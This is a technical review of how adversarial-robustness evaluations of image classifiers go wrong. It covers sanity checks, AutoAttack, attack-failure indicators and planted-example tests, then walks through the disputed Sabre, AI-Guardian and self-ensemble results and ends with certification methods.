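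An attack with a budget of 0.5 can change each pixel by half its range, which is enough to turn every image the same solid gray, so accuracy under that attack should be no better than random guessing. A higher reported accuracy proves that the evaluation contains a mistake, whatever the defense does, and a leading security conference has accepted two papers that reported one. The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is too small to turn every image gray, so the check works only if the paper also gives results for budgets of 0.5 or more.

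A similar argument applies at smaller budgets if two test images with different labels look alike. If they differ by at most 2ε at every pixel, the image halfway between them is within ε of both. The model gives that image only one label, so it cannot be robustly correct on both originals. Carlini and colleagues point out that the median MNIST digit is less than 9 away in Euclidean distance from some image with a different label, so a claim that attackers typically need a larger change is not believable.

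Readers can also compare the reported figures with each other. The table lists patterns that suggest a faulty attack.

| Reported result | Why it suggests a fault |
|---|---|
| The model is more accurate under attack than without one | The attacker may leave every image unchanged |
| PGD succeeds less often than a one-step attack | PGD repeats and corrects the same kind of step, so it should do at least as well |
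| The attack succeeds less often when the budget grows | A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one allows |
| An attack with no budget leaves accuracy above chance | The attacker could submit the gray picture every time |
| An attack without gradients beats one with gradients | An attacker who has the gradients is free to ignore them |

Developers sometimes report higher accuracy under attack than on clean images and explain it by arguing that their defense removes noise. Carlini answers that an "attack" that returns the image unchanged would then be stronger than the one they used. This comparison is valid only if both accuracies were measured on the same images.

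An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should reduce accuracy to zero, not just to chance. Unless the model gives every possible picture the same label, the attack can replace any test image with a picture that the model labels differently from the image's true class. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the attack's budget, meaning the amount of change allowed, and extending the graph until the attack always succeeds.

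The last pattern in the table is common in published results. Croce and Hein attacked one CIFAR-10 defense with a version of PGD that left 89.48% accuracy, while a gradient-free random search left 35.82%. A reader could have inferred from the gap that the gradients were misleading, and another gradient attack did reduce accuracy to 0%. But the pattern does not show how large the error is. On all nine MNIST models in the same study, the random search did at least as well as every gradient attack. On the one with a proven lower bound of 93.32% on accuracy under attack, the best gradient attack left 94.88%, so it overstated the model's robustness by less than two points.

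### The 2019 checklist

Most of these comparisons appear in the checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. It begins with flaws that can invalidate a whole evaluation, such as a missing threat model, an attack that omits part of the defense, or no reported accuracy on unaltered images. Other items apply only to some defenses. Developers should double the number of attack steps and confirm that the success rate does not rise. If the defense is randomized, they should fix the randomness and check that the attack then succeeds. If they invent a new attack, they should first try it on a defense that others have already broken.

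Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying at least 10,000 random changes to each image as a crude extra attack. If these find adversarial examples that the main attack missed, the main attack needs improvement. They also advise that if an earlier defense originally reported 99% accuracy and later work reduced it to 80%, a new paper should compare its results with the 80% figure.

The checklist calls its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". Its developers expect some useless defenses to satisfy every item, and they note that adversarial training does not satisfy them all. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the advice could overestimate robustness. A reviewer or a language model can easily check whether a paper includes a particular experiment, but judging whether the attack in that experiment suits the defense is much harder.

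### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's package of four attacks, has no settings for the developer to choose. Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The first steps are twice the size of the budget. At fixed checkpoints, if fewer than 75% of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, APGD halves the step size and continues from the best point it has found.

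One version uses the ordinary loss. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which depends only on the relative sizes of the class scores:

DLR = −(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The attack tries to increase the DLR, and the model is wrong once the DLR is positive. Suppose the correct class scores 7 and the next two score 0 and −3. The DLR is −7/10 = −0.7. If every score were 30 times larger, as in a network trained with defensive distillation, the DLR would be −210/300, which is still −0.7, but the ordinary loss would round to zero. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) ran the attack with each loss against defensive distillation. The model's accuracy was 99% under the attack with the ordinary loss and 0% with the DLR.

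Of the other two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack makes up to 5,000 random trials per image without using gradients. The variety matters because each attack sometimes fails badly. Across the 49 models that Croce and Hein tested, the largest gap behind the best attack was 89 points for APGD with the ordinary loss, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB. The DLR version was the most reliable, never more than 12 points behind. With gradients averaged over 20 runs, the package also lowered the reported accuracy of all nine models with random components, seven of them by more than ten points.

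Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack. If a defense does badly under AutoAttack at the perturbation budget used in its robustness claim, the claim is false. A good result shows that the defense withstood four general-purpose attacks, none of them designed specifically against it.

RobustBench, the leaderboard built on AutoAttack, now covers more than 120 models. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 table had 98 entries in July 2026, all published between 2018 and 2024. The leaderboard is therefore a good record of that period but gives little information about newer defenses. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first on CIFAR-10 as of June 2026.

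The organisers restrict which models they accept, to keep out defenses that merely stop gradient-based attacks from working. They also flag a model if Square Attack does better than the gradient attacks. Developers could tune a defense to survive AutoAttack in particular, so the organisers invite adaptive attacks from outsiders and want to show the best known robust accuracy for each model.

A reported "AutoAttack accuracy" may not come from the standard package. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out the FAB attack and used a quarter of the test images, and its figures were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. The paper discloses this difference, which is small but enough to change the order of two closely ranked models.

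*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that the result at a single budget leaves out too much, since one model can be more robust than another at the reference budget but less robust at a larger one. It instead plots robustness against budget, with a curve for each of four norms. Its attacks search for the smallest successful change to each image, so one run gives results for every budget. On most defenses, its combinations of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack. The curves are more informative than a single figure, but a better attack could still lower them.

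### Signs that an attack is failing

When a model keeps high accuracy under attack, that accuracy rarely shows whether the model is robust or the attack malfunctioned. Pintor and colleagues examined how attacks ran and defined six warning signs of malfunction.

| Warning sign | How to detect it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the computer cannot calculate it | BPDA |
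| Unstable loss | The loss changes by 10% or more on average across 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random samples |
| Discarded success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that is not one | Return the best image found |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps still improved the best loss by at least 1% of its total range | Use more steps or larger ones |
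| Failed transfer | The image fools a simplified copy of the model but not the real one | Attack the complete defense |
| Failure without a budget | The attack fails even when it may change the image without limit | Change the loss function |

Checking for the first two signs takes only a few images, ten in these experiments, and should come before the full attack. Pintor and colleagues identified discarded successes as a new problem and traced them to the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries. That code returned the image from the last step even if an earlier image had fooled the model.

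They then examined seven published defenses, most of which already had a reputation for flawed evaluations. They ran the original attack and the two APGD attacks on each defense, and used the warning signs to repair the original attack. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 images. For APGD, it shows the lower of the two results.

| Defense | Main fault in the original attack | Original attack | APGD | Repaired attack |
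|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | No usable gradient | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable loss | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable loss | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | Too few steps | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | Unfinished search | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
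| Deep neural rejection | Unfinished search | 75% | 2% | 3% |

APGD was enough for four of the seven defenses. It did worst against JPEG compression because it could not differentiate the compression step. Pintor and colleagues therefore had to attack an unprotected copy of the model and hope that the altered images would also fool the protected one. When they used BPDA and an attack that aimed for confident mistakes, accuracy fell to 1%. The repaired attack on k-winners-take-all, a network that keeps only its strongest internal signals, still showed two warning signs, so the 9% in the table may also be too high. As a control, Pintor and colleagues used ordinary PGD to attack an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, and neither attack showed warning signs.

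A warning sign does not always mean that a robustness figure is badly wrong. Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six well-regarded models, five of them from RobustBench. For each model, the attack failed on at least two of the ten images they checked, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. Yet an attack can fail far from the original image and still search effectively within 8/255 of it. To show that the published figures are too high, someone would have to find adversarial examples within that 8/255 budget.

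An evaluation without warning signs does not prove that a model is robust. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program has none.

### Planting adversarial examples

Another way to test an attack is to give it a problem with a known solution. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) altered defended models so that an adversarial example was guaranteed to exist for every test image. If the original attack cannot find these examples, its failure on the unaltered model is weak evidence of robustness.

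In most image classifiers, many layers turn a picture into a list of features, and a last layer turns the features into class scores. The test keeps the feature layers, where most defenses operate, and replaces the last layer. For each test image, it works as follows.

1. Take the original image and add random changes that are clearly smaller than the budget. These are the inner points.
2. Add random changes to the original image that use the whole budget. These are the boundary points.
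3. Run both groups through the model's feature layers.
4. Train a new last layer to separate the two groups, and continue only if it classifies every point correctly.
5. Run the original attack on the new two-class model, starting from the original image.

The new model puts the original image in the inner class and every boundary point in the other. Each boundary point is within the budget, so each is an adversarial example. The attack's score is the share of test images for which it finds an adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries, to check that the problem isn't too easy.

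Detectors need two versions of the test, because an attack must both fool the classifier and avoid rejection. In the regular version, the detector accepts the planted examples. The inverted version reverses the detector's decision, so the attack must find an example that the detector would normally reject. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

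Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen peer-reviewed defenses, and the original evaluations of eleven failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses. The other two had no published break, so the test could reveal something new about them.

One of these was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. The attack in its original evaluation found planted examples for only 4% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues found in the code that some layers kept updating their internal statistics during the attack, which changed the model's behaviour. They froze those layers and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found the planted examples for 100% of the images and reduced the real model's accuracy to 1% or less.

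The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues. The original attack on it targeted only the classifier and scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack that was also designed to imitate the features of normal images scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed, for different reasons. In one, the developers had called a working attack with the wrong input. The attack tried to move each image away from the label the model predicted instead of the true label, so it could correct the mistake if the model had already misclassified the image. The test could not reveal this error because its two-class models classify every original image correctly. In the other case, random changes alone succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to expose a weak attack.

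Testers can add inner points to make the planted examples harder to find, or boundary points to make them easier to find. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. A developer who wants to pass could make the test so easy that any attack would succeed, so a score means little unless the random-search result is reported with it.

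Four of the stronger attacks that had broken these defenses also failed the test. Those attacks were good enough to refute the published claims, but better ones probably exist. A failing score is therefore evidence that the attack is weak, but it doesn't show whether the defense is robust. A passing score shows that the attack can find planted examples in a modified model, but the real model's adversarial examples may be harder to find. Models without an ordinary last layer also need a redesigned test, which is difficult to make for some types of classifier.

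### One attack in several libraries

Even a well-known attack can be weak if the tester uses a poor implementation. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) describe AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Every attack got the same number of queries, counting both predictions and gradient calculations. AttackBench scored each attack on the best result it found, even if the attack later discarded that result.

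For each model, AttackBench plots accuracy against the budget for every attack. It then combines the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget into a single curve. An attack's optimality score depends on the area between its curve and this combined one. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best known result at every budget.

On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the loss function. Two developers could both truthfully report testing their defenses with APGD even if one ran a far weaker attack. A paper therefore needs to name the library and its version as well as the attack.

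A high optimality score is a good reason to choose an implementation, but the comparison covers only nine networks and measures attacks only against each other. If every attack missed the same adversarial examples, the best one would still score close to 100%. An implementation that works well on those networks may also fail on a new defense that breaks its assumptions.

### Training-time canaries

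Jung and Szyller propose an audit that plants mislabeled pictures, called canaries, in the training data. The idea comes from privacy research, where auditors plant unusual records to see how much a trained model reveals about them.

The auditor first trains a reference model on the normal data and uses it to pick training images that a small change should push into another class. Each chosen image, called a canary, is given the reference model's second-choice label, so a picture of a cat might be labeled "dog". The auditor then trains the defended model on the altered data and keeps only the canaries whose false labels the model has learned. Finally, the auditor uses a 20-step PGD attack to try to change each remaining canary so that the model predicts its true label.

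Jung and Szyller audited Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training and two variants. TRADES explicitly balances ordinary accuracy against robustness, and MART gives more weight to images that the model misclassifies. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 500 of the 50,000 training images (1%) were canaries. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| Defense | Attack success on ordinary images | Canaries learned | Canaries recovered | Recovered, as share of learned | Recovered, as share of all 500 |
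|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 36.8% | 337 | 307 | 91.1% | 61% |
| MART | 35.5% | 403 | 357 | 88.6% | 71% |
| TRADES | 38.7% | 490 | 315 | 64.3% | 63% |

Jung and Szyller conclude that the audit exposes weaknesses standard evaluation misses. Against the original form of adversarial training, the attack succeeded on 36.8% of ordinary images and 91.1% of learned canaries. It also needed smaller changes, recovering 61% of the learned canaries with half the budget.

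The two success rates measure different things, however. The ordinary attack makes the model misclassify a test image it had classified correctly, while the canary attack makes it correctly classify a training image that was given a false label. The canary attack should be easier because the rest of the training data supports the true label, and because the auditor chose canaries close to a decision boundary. None of this implies that the standard robust accuracy was too high. That accuracy hardly changed when the canaries were added, going from 49.4% to 51.3%.

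An experiment on TRADES helps separate the two effects. When Jung and Szyller chose both the images and the false labels at random, the attack still recovered 52% of the learned canaries, compared with a 39% success rate on ordinary images. Selection therefore cannot explain the whole gap, and false labels seem fragile in themselves. The evidence is limited because the model had learned only 88 of the randomly chosen canaries. A fairer comparison would use correctly labeled images equally close to a decision boundary.

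The audit is also a poor way to rank defenses. Counting only the learned canaries makes TRADES look much stronger than the other two, but it had learned nearly all 500, including many that the other models may not have learned. Its recovery rate across all 500 is close to that of the original method.

The results show that average robust accuracy can hide a group of training examples whose learned labels are easy to reverse. This could matter if a system has to remember rare cases that look like a more common class, though the experiments did not test such cases. Jung and Szyller say that the audit does not establish anything about an average sample. A low recovery rate would not prove robustness, because the search again relies on PGD and could fail through gradient masking. The auditor also has to train a new model with canaries, so the result concerns the training method and does not directly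 test the released model.

Jung and Szyller also audited two defenses with mathematical certificates, and the attack recovered no canary within its certified distance. But the certificates were much weaker for canaries than for ordinary images. Under randomized smoothing, which certifies a model's average behaviour under random noise, the mean certified distance was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images.

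## What happened when two disputed results were checked line by line?

Readers can tell from a paper's figures that an evaluation went wrong, but they have to read the code to find the error. Since 2024, researchers have publicly checked the code behind two disputed results. In the first case, where Carlini was the critic, a faulty line in the evaluation of a defense made the defense look strong. In the second, a faulty line in an attack that Carlini co-authored made a defense look weaker than it was.

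### The published figures for Sabre

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed a defense that filters the frequencies in an incoming image and reconstructs the image before the model classifies it. The filter is meant to remove whatever the attacker added. IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference, accepted the paper for its 2024 meeting.

Carlini found two impossible results in the paper's figures without needing to read the code. One graph shows more than 60% accuracy on MNIST under max-norm changes of 0.5, which are large enough to turn every digit solid gray. Another figure shows 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack.

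Diallo and Patras said the second result occurred because their defense had removed noise from the inputs, which raised the accuracy. Carlini answered that leaving the images unchanged, which gives 83% accuracy, would then have been a stronger attack than theirs.

### One wrapper too many

Sabre's evaluation code ran the filter inside a BPDA wrapper, although the filter already had a usable gradient. When Carlini deleted the wrapper from a single line and left the rest of the original attack unchanged, robust accuracy fell to 0%.

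A toy filter shows how much one line can matter. A picture has two pixels, both 0.5, and the filter replaces each with their average. The classifier computes 3 × left − right − 0.9 from the filtered picture and outputs "cat" if the result is positive. For this picture the result is 0.1, so the output is "cat". The attacker may change each pixel by 0.08.

If the wrapper treats the filter as if it left the picture unchanged, the attacker sees slopes of 3 and −1, and so darkens the left pixel and brightens the right one. The picture becomes (0.42, 0.58), but its average is still 0.5, so the filter erases the change and the score stays at 0.1. More steps would not help, because both pixels have already changed by the maximum allowed. The exact gradient includes the averaging and gives both pixels a slope of 1. The attacker then darkens both to 0.42, the score falls to −0.06 and the label changes.

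Diallo and Patras also defended their threat model and their use of the term "adaptive attack", but neither definition affects this result. The wrapper only has a purpose if the attacker computes gradients through the complete defended model, so Diallo and Patras had already assumed in their own evaluation that the attacker knew the complete defended model. Carlini ran the same attack with one correction.

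### Three revisions

Diallo and Patras replied that their released code was incomplete, and they released a new version. It contained a step that rounds the pixel values, which the paper had never described. This step needed a BPDA wrapper but did not have one. Carlini added the wrapper, again by changing one line, and broke the modified defense too.

The changed line sits in a short function that sets how coarsely the defense rounds. Written as mathematics, the function computes

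number of decimals = −⌊log₁₀(1.25 · ε)⌋ − 1, limited to 0 or 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. For the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, the logarithm is about −0.43, which rounds down to −1, so the number of decimals is 0. Every pixel becomes either black or white. An attacker who may brighten a black pixel only to 0.3 achieves nothing, because 0.3 rounds back to 0. Only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can be pushed across the threshold, and most pixels in MNIST lie outside that range. Rounding of this kind can make a model truly harder to attack on black-and-white digits, whatever the filter contributes.

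Colour photographs are different. For the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), the same formula gives rounding to one decimal place. An attacker can then push a pixel to a neighbouring level if it starts within 0.031 of a threshold. The thresholds are 0.1 apart, so this is possible for about 63% of pixels if their values are spread evenly. After rounding, each of those pixels moves by 0.1, about three times the attacker's budget. The rounding cancels some of the attacker's changes and enlarges the others. Diallo and Patras responded to the second break by saying that their fix needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10.

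The formula also requires the attacker's budget as an input, which is another difficulty. In the revised code, a budget of 0.07 gives eleven brightness levels, a budget of 0.08 gives two, and a budget of zero turns the rounding off. A tester who entered zero to measure ordinary accuracy and 0.3 to measure robust accuracy would be testing two different models, and a graph of accuracy against budget would combine results from several. A deployed system would have to use one setting for everything, because its operator would not know an attacker's budget.

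Carlini sent Diallo and Patras the second attack in late March 2024. Over the next six weeks he emailed them six times to ask for the adjusted code or a description of it, and he appealed to the conference's program chairs, without success. On 6 May, two weeks before the conference, he published both breaks. The new code arrived in late May, with a patch of about 300 lines. Carlini disabled one line and broke the revised defense. A third revision followed, and the last version of Carlini's paper is dated 1 July.

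| Version of Sabre's code | What Carlini changed | Break published |
|---|---|---|
| Original release | Removed a BPDA wrapper from the filter | 6 May 2024 |
| First revision, which added rounding | Added a BPDA wrapper to the rounding | 6 May 2024 |
| Second revision, with about 300 lines of changes | Disabled one line | 27 May 2024 |
| Third revision | Reversed one sign | 1 July 2024 |

### Was the rounding in the original experiments?

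Diallo and Patras said that the paper left out the rounding because it was not fundamental to their method and because a conference paper has limited space. The paper takes up 19 pages of the proceedings, and one sentence would have been enough to mention the step. Carlini's main objection is that the model without rounding should have survived his first attack if the step was unnecessary, and that the paper should have described the step if it was necessary.

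Carlini also reports that they made contradictory statements about whether the original experiments had included this rounding (discretization). If the experiments included it, the published figures came from a defense that nobody could have rebuilt from the paper. Otherwise, they came from the model whose robust accuracy fell to 0% when Carlini removed one wrapper.

Neither answer would repair the two impossible results, because they are just as impossible for a model that rounds its inputs.

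A later version of Sabre could still resist attack despite the four breaks, and readers can accept these results without sharing Carlini's general pessimism about such defenses. But a new version needs a new evaluation, and the accepted paper does not supply one. Each time Diallo and Patras changed the defense, the previous attack no longer applied to the current code, and testing had to start again.

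### AI-Guardian, the defense accepted a year earlier

AI-Guardian, a defense by Zhu, Zhang and Chen that IEEE S&P accepted in 2023, also had impossible figures. Carlini describes a graph in which attackers with a max-norm budget of 2.5 succeed only about 30% of the time. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 1 is already enough to replace any picture with any other.

Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, gives the budget as 2.0, which doesn't affect the argument. His two accounts also differ on the paper's result that an attacker who can overwrite the central 90% of an image succeeds less than 15% of the time. He calls this impossible in the later post but exceptionally unlikely in the earlier paper. The earlier description is more accurate, since a model could in principle learn to recognise digits from their borders. The attack success rates were also inconsistent,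 because on MNIST one attack succeeded 20% of the time with a budget of 0.75 but less than 10% of the time with a budget of 1.0.

AI-Guardian's developers train a network to label ordinary pictures correctly but to give a particular wrong label when a secret pattern covers a secret set of pixels. With the pattern added, a "3" might always come out as "8" and a "5" as "1". To classify a picture, the defended system adds the pattern, runs the network and translates the label back. The developers assumed that an attacker would have the network but not the pattern, the pixels it covers or the table of swapped labels. The attacker could also send pictures to the defended system and see its class scores.

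This access was enough for Carlini to recover all three parts of the secret.

1. To find the covered pixels, he submitted an entirely black picture and then 784 pictures that each had one pixel switched on, one for every pixel in an MNIST image. If switching on a pixel left every score unchanged, the pattern must have been covering it. This took 785 queries.
2. To find the table of swapped labels, he used only the network. Its developers had trained it to turn "3" into "8" when part of the picture changed, so an attack should push a "3" towards "8" more easily than towards any other digit. He ran ten steps of an attack for every pair of digits and picked the easiest target for each.
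3. To find the pattern, he started from a guess and adjusted it by gradient descent until his copy of the system gave the same scores as the real one. Each query returns ten scores, so about 78 queries supply enough equations for 784 unknown pixels. He could reuse queries from the first step.

Carlini tested the steps on 100 models he had trained with different secrets, and every step worked each time. Once the secret was known, an ordinary attack could target the complete defense. On the models released by AI-Guardian's developers, with a max-norm budget of 0.25, the attack produced a label chosen in advance on 92% of images and reduced accuracy to 0%. In the paper's summary, robustness falls from 98% to 8%. The 8% appears to be the share of images that did not get the chosen label, but the models misclassified those too.

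GPT-4 wrote the attack code under Carlini's direction, but the result does not depend on who wrote the code. AI-Guardian's developers had shared their source code and trained models, so both sides were looking at the same model and had little left to dispute. The developers acknowledged that the attack fooled their defense.

### An attack that exceeded its budget

In the second dispute, the attackers made the mistake. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defense called a multi-resolution self-ensemble. The defense gives the network noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and takes predictions from the network's intermediate layers as well as the last one. It combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax instead of a simple average, so that one badly fooled layer cannot decide the outcome.

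The defense had withstood several of the strongest standard attacks. When an attacker altered a picture to push it towards another class, the changes looked to people like that class. This suggested that the defense's gradients were useful to the attacker and that it did not rely on gradient masking.

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) argued that the gradients were nevertheless masked. They wrote an adaptive attack for the defense and reported that it reduced robust accuracy to almost zero under a max-norm budget of 8/255. Their co-authors included Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had led the 2020 re-evaluation of thirteen defenses.

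In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes how he found the error. He wrote his own version of the attack, which recorded the size of the changes as it ran, and could not get consistent results. He then read the attackers' code in their private repository. The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds, to refine the changes further in each round. Within a round, the code correctly limited the change to each pixel to 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, but each new round treated the previous round's altered picture as the original.

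In the first round, the budget allows a pixel that starts at 120 to reach at most 128. The second round starts from 128 and allows up to 136, and the third allows up to 144. When Fort reran the code, he measured maximum changes of about 15.8 after two rounds, 23.6 after three and 30.5 after four. Sixteen rounds could have let the attacker turn every picture solid gray, and twenty could produce a change of 160, twenty times the budget.

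In one example that Fort printed, the largest change was about 83/255, and the noise is obvious. Anyone who had looked at the altered images might have suspected a fault. But the attackers' PGD function was correct when read by itself, and they got the accuracy they expected, which gave them little reason to open the image files.

Jie Zhang, the first author, agreed with Fort's analysis by email on 10 December 2024. Tramèr wrote publicly two days later: "This was an unfortunate mistake, sorry about that."

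### The corrected figures

In February 2025 the attackers published a revised version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that admitted the bug and thanked Fort. With the budget enforced, their attack reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes.

The correction shows that Fort was right that the near-zero figures depended on forbidden changes, but the attackers were right that the defense is much weaker than standard attacks had suggested. The corrected attack still removed about 70% of the defense's measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and more than 80% on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model that Athalye and colleagues attacked in 2018 kept 47% accuracy under a budget of almost the same size, more than four times what this defense kept on CIFAR-10 under the corrected attack.

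Fort maintained in January 2025, before the correction, that the defense keeps "non-trivial" robustness. He reported a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under attacks that stayed within the budget. This is compatible with the attackers' 14% because the two teams tested different models. Fort tested a version that uses all 54 layers of a large network, while the attackers tested a smaller one from a demonstration notebook he had put online. His figure is also an upper bound, since a stronger attack than his own could lower it.

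Fort also questioned whether all of the successful attacks should count as failures of the model. In November 2024 he showed a lecture audience two pictures that an attack had altered within the budget. The model had classified a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience chose the same labels as the model. If a small change turns a picture into something else, the original label is no longer correct and the model has not made a mistake.

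That is a reasonable objection to the definition of robust accuracy, which assumes that no change within the budget alters the true label. But two pictures, shown with a limited set of answers, are not enough to establish how often this happens. To justify raising the 14% figure substantially, Fort would need to show people a random sample of the successful attacks, with the full list of classes available. The sample would also need unaltered pictures mixed in, because CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide and people misread some of them without any attack.

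### What attackers should publish

The revised *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* recommends that attackers save their adversarial examples to disk and check them with a separate script, which takes little code.

1. Load the original pictures and labels from the public dataset, not from the attacker's files.
2. Load the saved pictures and find the largest difference from the originals at any pixel. For a budget of 8/255 and ordinary 8-bit images, no value may differ by more than 8.
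3. Run the defended model on the saved pictures and count how many it still labels correctly.

The first step matters most here because the faulty attack code measured its changes by comparing each picture with the output of the previous round instead of the original. A script that loaded the originals independently would have reported a change of 83, when the limit was 8.

The script doesn't depend on how the attack works. It runs the model once per picture, whereas the attack may have run it thousands of times. The altered versions of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images take up about 31 megabytes uncompressed. Fort had to write his own attack and then read someone else's code to find an error that he could have found in minutes from saved pictures.

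If the attack uses finer steps than an 8-bit file can store, the attacker has to round the pixel values before the final test, because rounding may make a successful attack fail or push a pixel over the limit. If the defense is randomized, like the self-ensemble with its noisy copies, a saved picture may fool the model on some runs and not on others, so the attacker should report how many runs the picture was tested on and how many of them it fooled.

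Saved adversarial examples can settle a dispute only if someone checks them. Carlini had such examples for Sabre, but Diallo and Patras would not check them. If the files were public, a third person could at least do so.

### What defenders should publish

A defender cannot offer equally simple evidence, because saved pictures that failed to fool the model would show only that one attack had failed. But a defender can provide a fixed version of the model so that others can try their own attacks.

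Developers of a defense should publish a fixed, dated version of the code, the trained weights, every step that processes an image before classification, and every setting, including any budget the defense is told in advance. The reported figures should come from exactly that version. If the developers later repair the defense, they can release it under a new version number with new figures and keep the old version available. Critics could then refute the published claim without having to keep up with revisions, and the developers could still argue that the new version is better.

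This affected how hard each of the three defenses was to check. Carlini could confirm his attack on AI-Guardian's own trained models. For Sabre, he spent weeks asking for code that the paper should have described. Each side attacked a different version of the self-ensemble, so the corrected 14% and Fort's preliminary 20% cannot be compared until somebody runs the same attack on both versions.

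## Does a mathematical certificate remove the need to check?

A certificate covers every change within the budget, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet. A correct certificate would have ended the dispute over the self-ensemble. But somebody still has to check that the proof's assumptions hold for the real system and that the program that produced the certificate works. Researchers have found false certificates from several leading programs.

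### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values each pixel may take and uses it to bound the value of each neuron, layer by layer, up to the class scores. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, no permitted change to the pixels can alter the predicted label.

Suppose a picture has two pixels, with a left value of 0.5 and a right value of 0.3. One neuron adds the two values, and another subtracts the right value from the left. Each neuron outputs zero if its result is negative. The network's score is the sum of the two outputs minus 0.7, and a positive score means "cat".

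| Quantity | Original picture | Range at ε = 0.05 | Range at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left pixel | 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Right pixel | 0.3 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Neuron 1 (left + right) | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Neuron 2 (left − right) | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.0 to 0.4 |
| Score | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

Neuron 2 takes its lowest value when the left pixel is darkest and the right pixel is brightest. With a budget of 0.05, the score cannot fall below 0.1, so the label is certain to stay "cat". With a budget of 0.1, the lower bound is negative, so the method cannot prove that the label stays the same.

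The picture is in fact robust at 0.1. Adding the two neurons cancels the right pixel and leaves twice the left one, so the true minimum is 2 × 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.1. The method failed to prove this because it allowed the right pixel to be dark in one neuron and bright in the other.

Verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, tighten the bounds in two main ways. Linear bound propagation writes each bound as a formula in the pixels, which preserves cancellations like this one. Branch and bound splits the problem into smaller cases. Here, splitting the right pixel's range into four equal parts raises the lower bound to 0.05 in each part, which completes the proof. But large networks may need an enormous number of splits. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines both methods, won the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th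 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. The developer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and takes the network's most common label as the answer. The certificate applies to this vote, so a deployed system has to run the vote too. Let p be a lower confidence bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label. No change with a Euclidean norm below R can alter the vote, where

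R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network labels 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies "cat". The observed share is 90%, but some of that may be luck. With 99.9% confidence, the true probability is at least about 0.89. Φ⁻¹(0.89) is about 1.23, so R is 0.25 × 1.23, or about 0.31.

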